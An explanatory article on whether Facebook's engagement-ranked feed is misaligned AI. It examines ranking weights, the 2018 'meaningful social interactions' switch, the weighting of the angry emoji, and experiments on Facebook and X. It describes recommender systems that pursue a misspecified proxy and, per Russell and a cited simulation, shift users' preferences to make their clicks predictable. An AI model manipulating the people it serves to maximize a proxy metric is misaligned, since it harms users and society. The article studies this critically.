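# Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's engagement-ranked feed and the charge that it is misaligned AI

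## How the feed is ranked and why critics call it misaligned

News Feed is the main scrolling page of Facebook, the social network that Mark Zuckerberg co-founded in 2004 and still runs through its parent company, Meta. Facebook introduced the page in 2006 and renamed it Feed in 2022. Software orders the posts separately for each user.

The feed has also become a stock example in debates about AI. Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris and others cite such feeds as AI that is already misaligned. They argue that the software optimized for what engineers could measure (how much people clicked, commented and scrolled) at the expense of what people wanted. If they are right, billions of people have already lived with a small version of the problem that AI safety researchers fear in far more capable systems. Whether they are right depends on how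 the ranking works and which people one has in mind.

### From thousands of posts to one page

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Facebook uses one because of the volume of posts. Monika Bickert, then its vice president of content policy, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2021 that the average user had thousands of posts eligible for their feed every day, according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27* (2021).

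To rank the feed, Facebook first gathers candidate posts, such as recent ones from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, excluding any it has removed for breaking its rules. Removal is separate from ranking. In *Testimony for “Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism”*, Cathy O'Neil (2021) distinguished the "filter algorithms" that look for forbidden content from the "recommendation algorithm" that determines who sees what and when.

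For each post that remains, statistical models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. Bickert named some of the inputs: how often the user comments on or likes things from that source, how recent the post is, and whether it comes in a format, such as video, that the user tends to engage with. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

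score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight for likes; p₂ and w₂ could be the same values for comments. The post with the highest score goes to the top. A working system adds corrections to this score. For instance, Facebook ranks clickbait lower, along with what Bickert called borderline content, which breaks no rule but which the company would rather not spread.

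The score is an expected number of points. If a like earns one point and a comment four, a post's score is the average number of points it would earn if the software showed it to many users just like this one. Sorting by score fills the top of the page, where people look most, with the posts likeliest to earn points. What earns points is up to the company, and it matters a good deal, as some invented figures for two posts make plain:

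| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if every action counts 1 | Score if comments and reshares count 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| An angry political post | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. Changing only the weights moved the angry post to the top. Facebook made a broadly similar change in 2018, when it adopted "meaningful social interactions" as its ranking goal and gave comments and reshares more weight than likes.

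People choose the weights and, less visibly, the number by which a team judges whether a change to the ranking was an improvement. Engineers usually run an A/B test, in which they try a change on a random share of users and compare them with the rest. According to jasmi.news, a newsletter about AI and the people who build it, the industry custom is to ship the change to everyone if the right numbers go up and no obvious side effects appear. After a few hundred rounds of this, the feed will drift towards whatever the chosen number rewards, even if nobody decided that it should look that way.

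So it matters what Facebook's number was. At the 2021 hearing Senator Chris Coons, who chaired it, cited a report in MIT Technology Review that pay incentives at Facebook still depended on growth and engagement. Bickert answered that engineers had no goals or pay incentives "simply to increase time on the site". Harris, a witness at the same hearing, gave Coons a different picture, which Fox Business reported in *Ex-Google employee*. As Harris understood it, Facebook had briefly experimented with rewarding social impact and had then largely gone back to engagement, counted in sessions rather than in time on site. Both answers could be true at once, since a team can stop counting minutes and go on counting visits. (Harris was also passing on an understanding. He had worked at Google, not at Facebook.)

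### What "misaligned" means here

Engagement means recorded user actions: clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent. A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximize. Bickert told the senators that the ranking tries to put at the top whatever "the person will find the most meaningful". The software cannot measure directly how meaningful a post is to someone, so it records comments and likes as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers want.

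Comments can be a good proxy for what users value, since people often comment on things they care about. But people also comment on things that infuriate them, and an objective built on comments gives both the same credit. If the designers of the invented feed above raised the weight on comments because they wanted a page their users would value, the angry post at the top is a case of objective misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that leaves out or distorts part of what its designers or users want. The fault is in the formula, which the software followed exactly.

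A remedy could still rely on prediction. Bickert said that Facebook was expanding its surveys about which posts people found worth their time and would build the answers into the ranking. This adds a new p to the formula, the chance that the user would call the post worthwhile, with its own weight. The company then has to decide how much that chance should count when the other terms would rank posts differently.

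A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone made a mistake in specifying its goal. To call a system misaligned, one therefore has to say which people are meant, and those who apply the word to social media often leave that out.

### Who made the charge, and against whom

Harris came to the subject through the design of persuasive products and later adopted the vocabulary of AI safety. In a December 2020 podcast interview, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Harris called Facebook an indirect voting machine because it controlled the supply of information on which people vote. Harris said listeners should ask whether they trusted Mark Zuckerberg to make the best decisions on their behalf. The host, Robert Wiblin, was sympathetic to *The Social Dilemma*, the Netflix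 documentary that had made Harris famous, but was not fully convinced by its arguments.

In a broader opening statement to the Senate four months later, Harris named no culprit. Harris testified that people are worth more to platforms that depend on attention when they are "addicted, outraged, polarized, narcissistic, and disinformed", but did not think the companies had intended any of it. In one of Harris's examples, someone who clicks on a few articles claiming that masks don't work will go on to see endless evidence that they don't. This fits the ranking procedure well, because past clicks raise the predicted chance of similar clicks.

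Harris, however, has given two different explanations of what is wrong. He first blamed a business model that exploits attention, then said the problem was not the advertising but the promise that anyone's words can go viral to millions. Either fault can exist without the other, since a subscription site could still let rumours spread quickly and an advertising-funded site could do without resharing.

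Critics of the feed adopted the language of AI in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT was released. Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *The New York Times* that "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost" (*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They meant a primitive AI that chose which posts people saw, selecting for virality, reaction and engagement, and created no content itself. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center's summary of a talk by Harris and Raskin, used the technical term "misalignment" and attributed the problem to business models that encourage maximum engagement. By December, Raskin was calling the software that curates feeds a very unsophisticated AI, "misaligned with what was best for humanity", in proto.life's *social media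 artificial intelligence and the battle for your brain* (2023).

Harris has repeated the argument ever since, though the companies named vary. *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (Harris, 2024), published in *The Economist*, named Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris called TikTok, Twitter and Instagram "narrow, misaligned AIs just optimizing for one thing", keeping people scrolling. In another interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris recalled being frustrated at a conference of effective altruists (people who look for the most useful ways to do good) in about 2015, because they worried about a hypothetical runaway AI while a real one was "maximizing for a narrow goal at the expense of the whole".

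In March 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, Harris gave his clearest account of who social media harms. He called it a "baby AI" that was misaligned with the mental health of young people and with the flow of reliable information that democracies need. He also blamed it for wrecking democracies and for the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. Calling social media misaligned does not support these large causal claims, because a feed could be ranked without any regard for teenagers' mental health and still be a minor cause of their anxiety and depression.

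Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He argued that the software behind them clearly understands people's short-term preferences and keeps them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. He did not name any company. The remark is a parenthetical in a sentence that defines alignment as getting AI to act on what "we collectively" want over the long term, but the example concerns what "you" want. A person who regrets scrolling past midnight has a complaint about the feed, but that alone doesn't show that the feed works against what people collectively want.

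Harari's best-known example does name Facebook, and the harm in it is far graver. In *Nexus* (2024), he contrasts Vithuddha, a Buddhist abbot in Myanmar who sheltered Muslims from a mob, with Wirathu, a monk who preached against Muslims. In the contest for attention between such people, Harari writes in a passage reprinted in *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". They could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided" to spread hateful conspiracy theories. According to *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a blog post about the book, Harari uses the post's title phrase for the mismatch that today's information systems create.

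So the example belongs here, though "decided" is a strong word for sorting by score. The general formula has no term for hatred or compassion, and a sermon that draws few comments scores lower than a rumour that draws many. Harari also treats the ordering of the feed, the promotion of content and the recommendation of groups as one system, though different software may handle them. To know how much the ranking added, one would want a comparison with a chronological feed, on which Wirathu could also have posted.

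### Misaligned with whom?

An obvious objection is that the feed may be doing what Facebook wants. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the alignment of language models at OpenAI, defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". jasmi.news quotes this definition and observes that in practice H is usually the developer. If H is Facebook, and Facebook wants revenue, then a feed that holds attention and sells advertising is doing its job. Harris's own account in *The Economist* likewise describes the software's task as driving engagement in order to drive advertising revenue. That sounds like a tool serving its owner at other people's expense, a problem that older words than "misaligned" already describe.

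Whether the feed did what its owner wanted affects which remedies would work. If it did, the problem is the owner's incentives, and the remedies are the ones Harris favours, such as legal liability for harm or a move from advertising to subscriptions. A better objective would not help, because the company would have no reason to adopt it. If the feed failed its owner as well, the case is much more like the one that worries AI researchers, in which people who sincerely want a good result specify the wrong target and the system pursues it.

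The reply to the objection is that a system can also fail its owner's declared aims. Facebook has never said that it wants people angry. Bickert told the Senate that pushing people towards extreme content was not in the company's interest "financially or reputationally", because a few extra minutes on the site would be self-defeating if they made people less likely to use Facebook in years to come. She meant this as a defence, but in making it she conceded that short-term engagement can be a poor proxy even for profit. Zuckerberg had gone further. In a passage that Coons read out at the hearing, he had written that people left unchecked "will engage disproportionately with sensationalist and provocative content", to the detriment of public discourse. A company can easily declare aims without acting on them, so its declared aims count for more when it gives up some engagement to meet them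 than when it learns of a conflict and leaves the ranking alone.

The feed can therefore be aligned with the company in two senses, by raising revenue or by serving the aims its executives profess, and it may do one without the other. Internal documents and the company's own experiments are the best evidence on both.

Users are a harder case because they want several things at once. Their revealed preferences, which their behaviour suggests, may favour the angry post, while their stated preferences, which they give when asked, favour the cousin's photo. Altman's charge assumes that the long-term preference is the real one. That is plausible for someone scrolling at midnight, but people cannot always be wrong about what they click on. Researchers have begun to look for measures that do not rely on clicks. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method for scoring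 each post by how strongly it expresses each of the 19 basic human values in Schwartz's psychological theory, which include independent thought, novelty and pleasure.

A feed could satisfy its users completely and still harm society. Harari made roughly this point to Zuckerberg in a conversation that Zuckerberg posted online. According to Social Media Today, Harari said that showing people more of what they like may not benefit society at large. Even well-designed surveys of users cannot settle whether a feed harms society, because they leave out affected people who don't use Facebook, possibly including the Muslims whom the abbot sheltered.

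## Russell's claim that the feed changes its users

Stuart Russell accuses feeds of changing people, which goes further than Harris and Altman, who mostly accuse feeds of exploiting what people are already like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, Russell considers social media software that maximizes click-through, the share of displayed items that users click on. He says that the software's solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items that the user already likes, as one would expect.

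The feed gets more clicks from users whose clicks it can predict, because every wrong guess wastes a place on the page. Someone with a mild interest in twenty subjects is hard to serve, whereas someone who clicks on nearly every attack on a certain politician is easy. Russell's argument needs people who reliably click on something, since a user who never clicks is also predictable. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the software can get more clicks by pushing users towards whichever extreme is nearest. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

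Russell means this as an example of a flaw in AI generally. According to 80,000 Hours' summary for a 2020 podcast interview with him, what he calls the standard model of AI measures a machine's intelligence by how well it achieves a definite, completely known objective. But people are bad at stating what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell thinks nobody could list and correctly weight every goal and exception, or even know what the right ones are. He would rather build machines that start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from people's behavior. A feed built this way would not assume that users want whatever they click on.

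80,000 Hours and Quanta both illustrate Russell's argument with YouTube, where the recommendation system was meant to maximize viewing time and users had reported increasingly extreme recommendations. Some of the evidence that made the argument persuasive therefore came from YouTube rather than Facebook.

### Why it can pay to change someone

Suppose software shows a user one item in each of ten rounds, either a familiar one or an extreme one. The numbers here are invented. The probability that the user clicks on a familiar item is always 0.30. For an extreme item, it starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 after each extreme item shown, up to 0.60.

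| Rounds so far | Expected clicks, familiar items only | Expected clicks, extreme items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A system that plans one round ahead shows the familiar item, because its chance of a click is 0.30 and the extreme item's is 0.10. It makes the same choice every round and ends with 3.0 expected clicks. A system that plans over all ten rounds shows extreme items from the start. It gets fewer clicks at first, catches up in round five and finishes with 4.5. The whole gain comes from the change in the user, since ten extreme items would have produced only 1.0 expected click if the chance had stayed at 0.10. The system can learn this strategy from data in which people click on extreme items more often as they see more of them, without any concept of politics or of a mind.

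A system can shift people even if it plans only one step ahead. Another user might start with a 0.40 chance of clicking on extreme items. The one-step system shows those items immediately, because 0.40 is higher than 0.30, and after two showings the chance is 0.60. The system chose items to match the user's existing taste and strengthened that taste as a side effect.

Although the software doesn't plan ahead, its makers can also select for long-term engagement. Suppose engineers test a version of the feed that shows more extreme items. After three rounds it has less engagement than the current version, so they would drop it if they stopped the test there. If they judge by engagement over ten rounds, they keep it, and they may never find out that it won by changing its users.

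The ranking formula that Facebook has described adds up a user's likely reactions to each post, which looks much more like the one-step system than a planner. Russell describes a planner when he writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity". If the feed changes its users, it more likely does so as a side effect or through the engineers' choices.

### The request for evidence

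In 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether anyone had evidence that this was happening. He didn't doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do it. But changing people is hard, and he expected any gain from making them more predictable to be too small to detect, or tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. He also pointed out that a recommendation can lead to more clicks without changing anyone's preferences. Someone who discovers a new channel and then watches all of it may have had the same tastes all along. The invented example has the same weakness, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.60 could mean either that the user's tastes changed or that the user discovered something that suited their existing tastes.

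One reply directed him to *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Facebook engineers. It described the company's platform for reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Facebook had used the platform to decide which push notifications to send to people's phones. The older system predicted whether someone would click on a notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it, and combined these predictions in a weighted score, but it missed long-term effects.

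For each notification, the new system estimated Q(send), the total future reward if Facebook sent it, and Q(drop), the total if Facebook didn't. It sent the notification when Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by enough. Rewards came from interactions and activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification to keep the volume down. Engineers retrained the model every day on data from the people it had been notifying, and Gauci and colleagues reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions.

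By 2018 Facebook was running a system that planned ahead, on real users, with their activity as the reward. That answers part of Freitas-Groff's question, but not for the feed. Horizon included a method for choosing among millions of possible items, which is the kind of choice a feed involves, but the deployments in the paper are notifications and video streaming. The engineers also didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed. People may have opened the app more often because the notifications were better timed. Planning ahead can also protect users, since a system that counts only the next click isn't penalized for sending a notification that will annoy someone later.

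### A simulation with the premise built in

Russell and three colleagues then tried to show how a recommender's planning could change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which tastes and items were directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer it was to the direction of their tastes. Users repeatedly chose from lists of items, and their tastes gradually drifted towards ones that the lists made easier to satisfy. The simulation built in Russell's premise about predictable people by making users choose less randomly in certain regions of the circle, which let a recommender get more engagement out of them.

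The planning system drove users into one of those regions. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the one-step system, which shifted users the same way but much less. The researchers then scored the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start. The one-step system scored 1.99 and the planning system −0.08, which means that users would originally have got nothing out of what they were now choosing.

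This second score helps with the question of whose wants the feed should serve. A feed that changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones is aligned with that person now, but not with the person who first signed up. Ordinary engagement figures don't measure this difference, and Carroll and colleagues note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well as long as the user stayed engaged. Judging a feed only by users' original tastes would be too strict, though, because people also change their minds for good reasons. The researchers therefore also compared users with how they would have drifted under random recommendations. When they penalized the planning system for straying from both baselines, its engagement fell to 5.28 while its score by the users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

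None of this is evidence about a real feed. The paper acknowledges that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and that the setting was chosen so that manipulation would be rewarded. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in publicizing the study. It announced that the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", without saying in that sentence that the users were simulated.

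### Experiments on Facebook

The largest tests on real people took place around the 2020 US election, when outside academics and Meta's researchers altered consenting users' feeds for three months. The academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta was closely involved in the design. Michael Wagner, the professor assigned to evaluate the collaboration, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

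The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes the experiment closest to Russell's claim, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram. People who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US monthly user, compared with 37% more for people with the chronological feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization (hostility towards the other party).

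Two other changes to Facebook's feed had equally little effect on attitudes. In one experiment, about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). They saw far less political news and knew less about the news as a result, but were no less polarized. In the other, Iyer recounts, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

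These results count against the idea that Facebook's ranking was continually pushing people apart, at least to a degree that three months without it would undo. They are much weaker evidence about whether it had already done so. Most participants had presumably been using Facebook for years, and in the invented example, a user who has reached the 0.60 ceiling doesn't go back to 0.10 when the software changes. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, offered similar explanations: three months may have been too short, the platforms had been around for a long time, and people also get information elsewhere. Participants with chronological feeds also had friends whose feeds Facebook was still ranking, so the ranking could still affect them indirectly.

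In early November 2020, less than halfway through the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the chronological-feed study did not account for these changes. The changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, the researchers told Courthouse News. So for part of the study, the comparison group's "normal" feed ranked untrustworthy news lower than usual. This matters most for the finding that a chronological feed contains more untrustworthy content. It weakens the finding on attitudes less directly, but that finding also rests on a comparison with a mixture of Facebook's ordinary and emergency rankings.

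### Experiments on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could test the ranking without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect.

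The researchers traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them, so their posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. This is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as clearing the feed, because those experiments only took the ranking away. The effect also resembles the discovery Freitas-Groff had in mind, although here opinions moved as well. But the people on the chronological feed in this study had chosen it, and they may react differently from everyone else. Switching the ranking on or off had no effect on affective polarization, in line with the Facebook results.

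A second team did change affective polarization, by choosing more precisely what to alter in the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. A political post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving hostile posts down for some people and adding them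 for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

Over one week, people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.48. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.15 to 4.06 for the first group and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the effect lasted.

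The experiment supports the step in Russell's argument that people doubt most, that reordering a feed can change how its users feel about politics. But the researchers picked the posts, and they weren't trying to raise engagement. Neither group's engagement changed significantly, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which is not what Russell would predict. Political posts of any kind did draw more engagement than other posts, so software that ranks posts for engagement might still spread hostility by showing more politics.

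The case against Facebook therefore rests partly on evidence from X. Facebook's feed could probably shift people's attitudes, since X's can, and experiments that switch off the ranking for three months would easily miss a change that had happened years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less politically polarized. This is some evidence that Facebook as a whole has an effect, but deactivation removes friends, groups and news along with the ranking. Russell claimed that Facebook's software gains clicks by making people more extreme, and none of these experiments shows that.

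### "The wrong objective function"

In 2019 Russell debated Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in a Facebook comment thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun had just co-written an article that dismissed fears of an AI takeover. He wrote in the thread that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave click-through in social media as an example.

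LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also acted against clickbait and begun to favour posts shared by friends. Russell replied that this supported his point, since Facebook had stopped "because it was the wrong objective function". He said the company had put that objective into a system that was super-powerful, though not super-smart, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun called the story "unremarkable" because no one can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people correct the incentives when bad effects emerge.

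Russell was right that competent people would give a powerful system a bad objective. Facebook's engineers were competent, and they still spent years on targets that the company later gave up. Safeguards help only against problems that someone has thought of. But the change of target is weaker evidence of harm than Russell's "QED" suggests. Clickbait alone would have been reason enough to stop maximizing clicks, even if the feed had made no one more extreme.

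LeCun was right that the objective could be changed, and Russell accepted this ("Fortunately they were able to reset it"). But Russell still worried that the new objective was presumably just as fixed as the old one, inside a profit-maximizing corporation that nobody can switch off. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who was moderating, added that as systems and companies grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

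Correction also depends on somebody noticing a problem. Clickbait is fairly easy to notice because readers know when a headline has misled them, but a slow change in people's politics is much harder to notice because the changed users keep clicking and may be content. LeCun's remedy is therefore weakest against the harm Russell alleged, unless the company also tracks its users' attitudes over several years and compares them with those of people who never had the ranked feed.

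## The 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018, Zuckerberg announced the correction that LeCun pointed to. Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). News Feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook at first, but thought the change would be better for them and for the business in the long run.

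He also took up "time well spent", Tristan Harris's slogan in his campaign against products designed to hold attention. In its results for 2017, Facebook (2018) quoted him as wanting to make sure "people's time is well spent" and reported that changes to the site had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). The drop came before the 2018 switch, in the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook had started showing fewer viral videos. Some of it might have happened anyway. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) pointed out that Nielsen and Comscore, which measure audiences, had already found Americans spending fewer minutes on the site.

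Accounts differ on what happened to time spent after January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked company documents, reported that it fell as predicted. But Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the same leak, cited a 2019 internal note that listed time spent looking at News Feed among the things that had gone up. Both could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook.

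The leak also revealed a motive that Zuckerberg had not stressed. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Zuckerberg had written publicly that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching videos, but he did not mention that interactions were declining.

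A company can reasonably have both motives, but each needs a different measurement. It can count comments to see whether people are commenting again, but it has to ask people whether they are better off.

### How Facebook scored an interaction

Facebook's data scientists had a little over a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The weights also drew on experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, which the team used to predict how many more original posts people would write.

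The resulting metric, MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Text counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). The two articles differ on replies to event invitations. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group or 0.3 if they were strangers.

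Hagey and Horwitz describe these points as a measure of the change's success, which may differ from the live ranking formula because the metric counts interactions that have happened, while the ranking has to predict them. The two were probably close, though. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, an article for *The Washington Post*, that the ranking software itself gave a reaction the weight of five likes from 2017, and a reply the weight of up to 30.

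Here is what the points do to two invented posts, if interactions between friends count in full:

| Points used | Holiday photo with 200 likes | Political post with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments |
|---|---|---|
| As launched | 200 | 20 + 50 + 300 = 370 |
| As launched, but angry reactions count for nothing | 200 | 20 + 0 + 300 = 320 |
| As launched, but everyone reacting to the political post is a stranger | 200 | 370 × 0.3 = 111 |

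The quarrel's 40 interactions outscore the photo's 200, mostly because of the comments. The angry reactions, which later got most of the publicity, add little to the score here. Closeness matters a great deal, since the same quarrel among strangers would score lower than the photo. Weighting by closeness was the part of the metric that best matched Zuckerberg's announcement, and it seems to have done some good. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

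### What Facebook's staff found

Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The change had worked by the company's usual measures. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. This is the most direct evidence of objective misspecification in the leak, because the score had improved and these were the people it was supposed to serve. It doesn't show what they disliked, however. Facebook had also cut back on posts from publishers, and some people may just have wanted those posts back.

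In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's animal videos and self-care articles were struggling. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," he wrote. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But his example was a post that had succeeded, which makes him more credible than if he had only complained about losing readers.

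Facebook's own researchers looked into it that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The arguments may have attracted readers, or provocative headlines may have attracted both arguments and readers, but in either case a publisher that wanted clicks had a reason to provoke people.

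Political parties told Facebook that they had already changed what they posted. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative in response to the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and parties that run ugly campaigns have a motive to blame Facebook. Still, Peretti described the same incentive, and his business was very different from theirs.

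Facebook's normal testing would have had trouble catching this. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had run three tests of the points on some of its users before launch. Such tests can measure how people react to a new ordering of existing posts, but not how a political party will write once everyone's feed uses that ordering. A party has no reason to change its posts for a small test group, and any posts it did change would also reach everyone else.

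Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to people who blame the 2018 change for polarization as a whole, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos about what the feed rewarded. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that claim. He said people would find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had an integrity team to track these down and reduce the harm.

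### The angry reaction

Facebook spent three years correcting the weight it gave the "angry" emoji. In 2017 it made reactions worth five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. Zuckerberg at one point encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, but the software counted that click in favor of showing more posts of the same kind.

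In 2018 the company cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, but managers rejected a proposal to give different emotions different weights worldwide. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Public relations played some part in the choice. Metz quotes a staff note from July 2020 about consulting the communications team on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

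The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that the coverage had left out the "love" reaction, which had carried the same weight as "angry" and which people used about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week against 429 million). So it's wrong to say that Facebook's emoji weights mainly promoted anger. But these totals don't show which posts gained from the weights, and the posts that gained from angry reactions were disproportionately ones Facebook was trying to suppress.

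The software was not very good at suppressing posts it classified as bad. It could halve a post's score, which was enough to push a post with a typical score of a few hundred far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion, so they would stay at the top even after their scores were halved.

When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The company had been promoting harmful posts for years, apparently without benefiting from it, which is a good example of the kind of mistake that worries AI researchers. Greed would be a better explanation if users had become less active after the change.

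### The downstream boost

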